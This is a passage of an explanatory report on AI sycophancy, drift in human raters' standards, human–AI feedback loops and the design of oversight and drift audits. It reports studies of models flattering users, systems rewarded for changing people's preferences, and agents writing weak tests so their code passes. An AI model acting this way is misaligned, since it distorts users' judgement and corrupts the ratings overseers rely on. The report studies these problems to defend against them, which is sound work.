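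On the requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's actions 39 percent of the time, and Cheng and colleagues reported that the models' rate was "48% higher". This seems to mean 48 percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 87 percent. Their headline figure, that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do, appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the 51 must be in percentage points because the human rate it is compared with was zero. But the models' rate counts only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user did, which for the median model was 885 of 3,027.

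Training on preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. The base model only predicts text. It then learns to imitate example answers, which is called instruction tuning, before it is trained on preferences. The sycophancy scores, averaged over the three models, were as follows.

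| Test | Base model | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Affirms the user in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the second and third rows came with instruction tuning. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3, which sided with users' opinions 82 percent of the time after preference training and 94 percent after a final training stage. That stage rewards answers that software can check, so human ratings probably did not cause the increase.

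The results do not fully rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. OpenAI says the example answers for its instruction tuning come from people or from existing models. A new model trained to imitate a sycophantic older model's answers can pick up the preferences of the people who rated the older model. The three open models also learned from fixed collections of comparisons, whereas the GPT-4o update used ratings from ChatGPT users.

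All of these scores depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the test in the first row, reports that phrasing the same input as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. It adds that researchers seldom check their automated judges against human perceptions of sycophancy. Neither set of measurements covers the closed models that companies released in late 2026, so their sycophancy remains uncertain. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

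### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where most people would think they were wrong, then read an AI reply that did or didn't take their side. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one.

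| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's supposed author | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, but still clear. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed the effects. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on such ratings would therefore favour the answers that had made people less willing to apologise.

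These comparisons are between flattering and critical replies, so part of the gap may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. They also don't show that anyone's standards changed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a preprint of the same work, reports that flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. Someone who reads mostly about their own side may feel more certain without changing their view of what calls for an apology. Researchers could test whether standards changed by asking participants to judge similar disputes between strangers.

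### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with real users from one week in December 2025. Their study, *Who's in Charge?*, was led by Anthropic, which makes Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which covers conversations that could distort a user's beliefs and ones in which the user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

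Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. The classifier found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. It found no user whose value judgements had clearly become distorted, but a single conversation seldom reveals such a change.

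The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and in those where users had apparently come to believe something false. They were much less common than average where users had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own. The classifier often recognised these cases from users' expressions of regret. Users tended to approve of harmful conversations unless they had noticed the harm.

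This supports the main assumption of the simulations, that some people reward answers that may be bad for them. It doesn't show how those people would have rated a better answer, because each rating applies to a whole conversation and they had no alternative to compare it with. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the model, the users or the mix of raters changed.

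They also tested a reward model by writing 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering answers and collecting 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, which may have offset the influence of users' approval. That would fit OpenAI's account of a primary signal that limited sycophancy.

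### Graders who revise their criteria

There is much less evidence that models change their raters' standards than that they adapt to weaknesses raters already have. Some of the evidence for changing standards comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study in which nine people who build products with language models graded a model's output. The model had picked out well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. The participants had up to 40 minutes and used a tool that helped them turn their criteria into automatic checks.

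Five of the nine people changed their criteria as they graded. They added new ones when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted old ones to suit what the model produced. Two people began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often answers did this, they wanted to pass those in which most of the items were proper nouns.

Loosening the rule for passing an answer can make a model seem to improve even if its answers stay the same. If 40 of 100 answers contain only proper nouns and another 30 contain mostly proper nouns, changing the requirement from "only" to "mostly" raises the pass rate from 40 to 70 percent.

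But revising a criterion can also be a sensible response to experience. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. The graders may have discovered what they had always wanted, or they may have settled for what the model could do, and the study can't show which. All nine had also asked the tool for suggestions, which another language model supplied, so their criteria were not purely personal. The researchers doubt that the criteria would have stabilized with more time, since new outputs keep raising new questions, but they observed only one session per person.

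### Learning a machine's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured changes in judgement in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each array looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave that answer 65 percent of the time.

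The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers gave it random labels, 53 percent of them "sad", it called every array sad. With no pattern to find, that was the best strategy, because it was right 53 percent of the time and random guessing would be right only half the time. Training on ratings can similarly turn a slight preference for flattery into a habit, because it favours whichever answer has even a small advantage.

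A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had called 49.9 percent of arrays sad. The share they called sad before seeing the network's answer rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

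People who worked with human partners did not become significantly more biased. Those partners, at about 55 percent, were less biased than the network, so there was less bias to learn. To separate the effect of the partner's answers from the effect of the partner's label, Glickman and Sharot told some people that the network was a person and others that the human partners were an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad" in the last block |
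|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 54.6% |

Both the more biased answers and the AI label increased the effect. In a separate task, people estimated what share of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, and a biased one raised their estimates. The two effects were about equally strong, but people believed the biased algorithm had influenced them less.

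A person's threshold for calling an array sad rather than happy is much like a rater's standard of judgement. But this task had correct answers, and Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from an AI one believes to be superior. They did not test whether the bias lasted. They also did not retrain the network on judgements from the people it had influenced, so the experiment tracked influence from people to the machine and then to other people, but not back to the machine.

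### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that if that loop continued, a population could eventually become confident of something false and hard to persuade otherwise. In their account, models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to people with added authority, and then learn them again from the same people. They support this argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

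In the mathematical model, $n$ users and one AI estimate the same unknown number. Each has private evidence of strength $p$, which grows steadily over time. The AI also counts every user's confidence with weight $\lambda_1$, and each user counts the AI's with weight $\lambda_2$. Their confidence $q$, which measures how precise they think their estimate is, changes as follows:

$$q_{\text{AI}}\leftarrow p+n\lambda_1 q_{\text{user}},\qquad q_{\text{user}}\leftarrow p+\lambda_2 q_{\text{AI}}$$

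Users double count evidence when they treat the AI's estimate as independent, because it partly repeats what they told it. Each loop multiplies the double-counted confidence by $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$. With $n = 100$ users and both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so this confidence shrinks and everyone approaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so it outgrows the new evidence and early errors become permanent.

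Qiu and colleagues prove that above a factor of 1, the group has no chance of converging on the true value. But a belief counts as false here if it is not exactly right. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, and with many users much of the early error could average out. The result also depends on nobody correcting for the double counting. Fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users would work against lock-in, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how these forces would balance.

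The simulation used opinions instead of numbers. One hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with views on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. Over many rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. The simulated people were all the same model, with instructions about how much to trust the authority. They may have converged because that model tends to agree with summaries, which real people might not do.

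The field data come from WildChat, a set of about 840,000 conversations between 167,000 people and OpenAI's models, collected through a third-party website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They expected variety to fall over time. It fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever a new version replaced an old one. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches they could study, though other measures gave mixed results for one switch. When they followed the heaviest users, they found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

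Even a clear decline would be hard to interpret. A new version differs from the old one in more than its human data, and people may change what they use it for. The measure also tracks what people write about, not what they believe, so someone who starts asking only for tax help may still hold the same varied opinions. A company could test the hypothesis more directly by randomly assigning users to a model retrained on recent conversations or to one retrained on an equal amount of older data. It could then survey both groups' beliefs over several rounds of retraining.

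## Designing oversight when the overseer can change too

A company that trains a model on raters' verdicts has to set up its oversight before anyone knows how much the raters will change. It must choose whose judgement counts, how often the model and the criteria may change, how far ahead the system may plan, what stays out of training, how to test for drift, and when to stop. The oversight has to be set up first because a test for drift needs an earlier standard to compare with, and that standard can't be reconstructed later if nobody recorded it.

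### Whose judgement counts, and from when

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a system whose actions can change a person's preferences. In one example, the system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he values an exposure at −100 points. The first exposure turns him into a believer, and from then on he values each one at +100. No plan is best by both sets of preferences, so the designer must decide which set counts.

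If the system adds up Bob's reactions at the time, the first exposure subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100, so converting him raises the total only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. If the system counts only his final preferences, converting him raises the score after a single step, because Bob rates the exposure after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues compare this with ordinary training on human ratings, where people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

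Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts as a sceptic. If he is a believer when the company measures his preferences, the system will keep him believing, and will win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Measuring again later may not help, because a believer will repeat that he wants conspiracy theories.

An assistant judged by a person's initial preferences can also be rewarded for changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

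Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final preferences | Ignores all earlier objections, so any change that ends in approval counts as a success |
| Initial preferences | Can lock people in, or serve an ambition they no longer have |
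| Preferences people would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people develop further, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Preferences at each moment, without altering how they develop | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| The next reaction only | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick it, and satisfying it can still change the person |
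| All the preferences a person could come to have | Allows only what every one of them rates at least as highly as inaction |

The last objective is the most cautious. It would leave Bob alone, since the sceptic objects to every exposure. It would also stop a tutor from changing a pupil's tastes if the pupil's present self objected at all.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows how preferences change and that the system has some way of doing nothing. A feed has no obvious way to do nothing, because it always has to show something. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

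It would be a mistake to freeze the raters' standard on the first day, because a rater who has read a thousand summaries may notice omissions that she missed in her first week. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue against treating preferences as fixed targets. People form preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others, and schools and public health campaigns shape them on purpose. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, describes how a system with an outdated standard ranks answers by a reward that the user no longer holds.

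For most purposes, a team should train on current criteria but keep the old ones, with dates and examples, as a check. The team can compare raters' verdicts from before and after long use of the model, just as doctors can compare what a patient wants with a stimulator on and off. If the verdicts differ, the team can ask the raters why and see whether their reasons persuade someone who has not used the system. A few criteria, such as never inventing a drug dose, should not change without approval from people outside the loop.

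Each choice has its own signs of failure. If the team froze the standard too early, users will complain about things the criteria don't mention. If it follows current judgement too closely, raters will start to pass outputs they once rejected, without being able to say what they have learned.

### How often the model and the criteria may change

Frequent updates to the model correct faults sooner, but slower updates give the team time to see how people respond to one version before the next arrives. Slow updates are not a safeguard on their own, though, because a learner that waits for the other side to settle before each change can end up being the one the other side adapts to.

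The model and the criteria should not change at the same time. If both change in March and approval rises by six points, nobody can tell which change was responsible. When the criteria do change, raters can score the same batch of outputs under the old and new versions, which shows how much of the change in approval comes from the criteria. Raters tend to revise their criteria as they work, so the team could collect proposed revisions and adopt them on set dates.

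A new rater can have the same effect as a new rule. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 scored recordings of a voice-and-video agent that interviews job candidates. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter one joined in May and scored about half of each later batch, which would have lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. As a result, the raw scores flattened, although the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.53 between March and August.

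The adjustment is possible because both reviewers scored the same batches, but it assumes each reviewer's severity stays constant. If both became more lenient at the same rate, the difference between them would stay at 0.79, and the higher scores would look like an improvement in the model.

Training raters together can make them more consistent, but it has a similar limit because a consistent group can still drift. This applies even to a careful procedure like the one in *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026). Three raters first scored five sessions separately. They then discussed their disagreements with a moderator, agreed on how to interpret the criteria without rewriting them, and scored 209 sessions in random order. They never saw the scores of the AI judge under study, so those scores could not influence them.

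Designers sometimes deliberately change how raters choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers how to make people's choices fit the mathematical model of preference that a learning algorithm assumes. This may give the algorithm cleaner data, but it also means the overseer is adapting to the machine. A team that does this should keep a sample of ratings from before the raters' training to see what it changed.

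Zhang and Esposito also work out how often to evaluate a system that keeps changing. If each round of evaluation costs $c$, drift adds variance $q$ to the system's quality each week, and $\kappa$ is the cost of each unit of uncertainty, the best interval between rounds is roughly

$$h^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}$$

If drift variance builds up four times as fast, the team should evaluate twice as often. The formula assumes each round is large enough to keep sampling error small. For the interviewing agent, an evaluation became too uncertain to be useful after about five weeks. That estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden jumps, so other teams would need to measure their own rate of drift. The same reasoning could apply to a standard of judgement that drifts.

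### How far ahead the system may plan

A system that optimises over months can learn to change people now to get better ratings later. A shorter horizon removes the reward for influence that pays off only after the horizon ends, but it can also hide delayed harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but erodes trust over time. A system that optimises only for the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it.

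*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep the training horizon short without making the system short-sighted. For each step, the system receives

$$\text{reward}=r^{I}+r^{A}$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate result and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Training maximises this sum one step at a time. In the feed with two items, the system would get no credit for the extra clicks that came after item A had changed the user's taste. It would show A early on only if the overseer thought that was a good idea.

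*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a training method meant to prevent a kind of cheating in programming. An agent that writes both the tests and the code could learn to write tests that almost any code would pass. The method trains the agent on each step separately, so it can't be rewarded for writing weak tests when its code later passes them. The paper reports that the method prevented this kind of cheating in language-model agents, but warns that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

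The method also makes the overseer's standard more important, because $r^{A}$ is now the system's only source of long-term goals. If the overseer slowly comes to approve of flattery, the system will learn flattery no matter how short its horizon is.

The limit on the system's horizon also has to cover how engineers choose which version to keep, since that choice can select for long-term effects. The horizon is probably too long if the system accepts worse reactions early in a relationship to get better ones later. It is probably too short if immediate ratings rise while people come back less often. To detect a horizon that is too short, the team needs a long-term measure that the system does not train on.

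### Judges and measures kept out of training

Training a model on a measure can stop that measure from tracking what it stood for. With the GPT-4o update, for example, users' approval was a poor check on the new model because their thumbs-up ratings had also helped to train it. But a team that holds a measure back gives up a signal the model could learn from, which makes it tempting to train on them all.

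Outside raters, meaning people who have had little contact with the system and whose verdicts never enter training, can show whether the model has improved for anyone besides its regular raters. They will lose their independence if they judge its outputs every week, so the team has to replace them from time to time. They may also lack expertise, so a doctor who has never used the model would be a better outside rater for medical answers than a random member of the public.

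A measure that doesn't depend on ratings is also useful. Zhang and Esposito compared their adjusted scores with support tickets and found that tickets about interviews fell by about 10 percent a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the finding that the agent improved. But the number of tickets also depends on how readily people complain, which can change when different people use the system.

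A held-out measure can still influence the system if a team uses it to choose which version to release. Suppose the team tests 20 equally good versions on a held-out measure with a standard error of 2 points. By luck alone, the best will score about 3.7 points above the average. If the team releases that version and repeats the process every month, it is training the system on the measure by hand. It is safer to use the measure only to block a version that another test has already selected, and to keep a fresh batch of items for occasional use. A score that keeps rising on the familiar items but not on the fresh ones is the warning sign.

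### Testing for drift

A team can check whether a judge has changed by asking it to judge old material again. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies this to language models that grade the output of other AI systems. When the grades fall, the system being graded may have become worse, or the company that supplies the grading model may have changed that model without notice. At regular intervals, Li's method has the current judge score an item from an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels. Changes to the system being graded can't affect these items, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The method detected a switch to another version of the judge in all 60 test runs. When the judge received stricter instructions instead, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

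Human judges are harder to test this way because they may remember the items. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people for their preferences can help form those preferences. A team can reduce both problems by mixing unmarked old outputs in with new ones and by keeping some that no regular rater has seen.

People's standards can change a lot without anyone intending it. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can reject both as bad. They used only votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. The same voters became harsher over time, and controlling for the kinds of prompts people wrote made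 little difference to the results.

These voters became stricter, probably because better models raised people's expectations. Raters whom a model has won over would become more lenient. Chen and colleagues can't rule out other influences that grew over the same months, and they can't tell whether voters raised their standards or looked more closely.

People's choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while outright rejections kept rising. Comparisons are therefore better than pass-or-fail verdicts for tracking a model over time. They do not protect against every kind of drift, though, since raters who come to prefer flattery will also choose differently between a flattering answer and a blunt one.

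Newcomers to the site also became harsher. With each later month of arrival, the chance that a person's first recorded vote rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points. New raters in June therefore don't apply the standard that new raters applied in January. Outside raters can reveal a change that comes from working with one particular model, but not a change in what the public expects of AI, because their own expectations change too.

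Chen and colleagues removed most of the shared drift in votes by measuring it on other models. For 18 frequently judged models, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. When they subtracted the drift in votes on pairs that didn't include the model being measured, the average rise fell to 0.19 points. They recommend reporting one measure based on a fixed standard and another based on the current standard, because a change in what users need is a reason to change the system.

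A smaller study shows how drift in people's judgment can make a system appear to improve. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas, tuned the system to those ratings, and asked the same people to rate a new selection. Each round also included the same human-written idea as a control. The tuned system seemed to do better, but the control idea's rating had also risen, by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, and the system's gain disappeared when the team subtracted that rise.

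That rise was not statistically significant (the 95 percent interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01), so it is weak evidence that standards moved. Still, because of it, the team couldn't credit the gain to the tuning. Individual ratings were so noisy that one person's score for the same idea had to move by about 4.4 points to count as a real change. An audit therefore needs many anchors and many raters.

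### A worked audit

Suppose a company has a model that answers customers' questions. In January, the company's regular raters approve 70 percent of a sample of the model's answers. In June, they judge the same answers again, mixed with new ones, and outside raters judge both the old and new answers.

| Raters | January outputs | June outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular raters in January | 70% | |
| Regular raters in June | 76% | 82% |
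| Outside raters in June | 70% | 71% |

The company's usual report would show approval rising 12 points, from 70 to 82 percent. But the regular raters now approve 76 percent of the January outputs, which haven't changed, so 6 of the 12 points come from a shift in their standard. The other 6 are the model's apparent gain, but outside raters see a gain of only 1 point. The simplest reading is that the regular raters became more lenient and the model mostly learned to please them in particular.

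How much of this could be chance? With 500 outputs in each sample, the standard error of an approval rate $p$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{500}}$$

which is about 2 points for every figure in the table. The difference between the outside raters' two figures has a standard error of about 2.9 points. Their 1-point gain may therefore be nothing, but a real gain of 6 points would also be compatible with it. Detecting a true gain of 1 point with 80 percent probability would take about 33,000 outputs from each month.

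The two groups disagree by 5 points on how much the model gained, but that difference is also uncertain, with a standard error of nearly 4 if the four figures are independent.

The shift in the raters' standard is the firmest result because the same raters judged the same outputs twice. Suppose that the second time, they switched from rejecting to approving 8 percent of the January outputs and from approving to rejecting 2 percent. The net change would be 6 points, with a standard error of only 1.4 points.

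These calculations treat the 500 outputs as independent. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), when many replies come from a handful of questions, the sample size that matters is the number of questions. If the company's 500 outputs were 50 answers to each of ten questions, the audit would be much less precise than it looks. Likewise, a thousand verdicts from two raters are weak evidence of how raters in general have changed.

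The company should also compare the two groups' verdicts on individual outputs. The outside raters approved 70 percent, as the regular raters originally did, which suggests that they apply a similar standard. But two groups can each approve 70 percent while agreeing on as few as 40 percent of the outputs. And if customers asked easier questions in June, both groups might approve more answers even if the model hadn't improved. To rule this out, the company can run the January and June models on the same questions.

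The regular raters may instead have learned, over five months, to recognise good answers that outsiders undervalue. To test this, the company could ask them why they now approve certain January outputs, then show their explanations to some of the outsiders. If a regular rater points out that a short answer was correct and complete, an outsider may well agree. If the rater says only that it "sounds right", the rater has probably just got used to the model's style. An expert could also check a sample of the outputs for factual errors without seeing either group's verdicts.

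### When to stop or roll back

A team should set its limits before it sees the results, since it is easy to find reasons to approve a release that everyone has worked on. The limits also have to account for repeated testing. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a team that runs twelve independent tests a year has a 46 percent chance of at least one. Li found that a common method, testing a moving window of recent scores after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed. A team can correct for this with a stricter threshold for each test or a method designed for continuous checking.

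The response should fit what the audit found. In the invented example, outside raters don't think the model has become worse, so the results justify pausing training on the regular raters' approval until the company knows why their standard changed, but they don't justify a rollback. A clear fall in the outside raters' approval, or a rise in factual errors, would be a reason to restore the January model even if the regular raters preferred the new one.

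To do that, the company has to keep earlier reward models, dated ratings and each version of the criteria, as well as a copy of the model. If it keeps using a reward model trained on ratings from the period of drift, the next round of training will push the restored model in the same direction. The rollback will not restore the raters' earlier standards. Since they approve 82 percent of the June outputs and 76 percent of the January ones, they will probably think the restored model is worse, and their complaints would be weak evidence that the rollback was a mistake.

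Someone whose performance isn't measured by the approval rate should decide whether to stop. That person also needs to see the held-out results, because the regular ratings will look best when the raters have become most lenient.

The law sets an outer limit in some places. The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, according to Justine Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and substantially distort people's behaviour, leading them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The company need not have intended the distortion. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of annual global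 turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban include techniques that affect how people form values and opinions among subliminal techniques. They also consider how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible when assessing its severity. Both points apply well to learning loops. But the threshold is high, and Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists companion systems designed to increase engagement without manipulation or deception among the examples unlikely to cause significant harm. A 6-point shift in what a company's raters accept would almost certainly be legal, so the company has to set its own limit well below the legal one.
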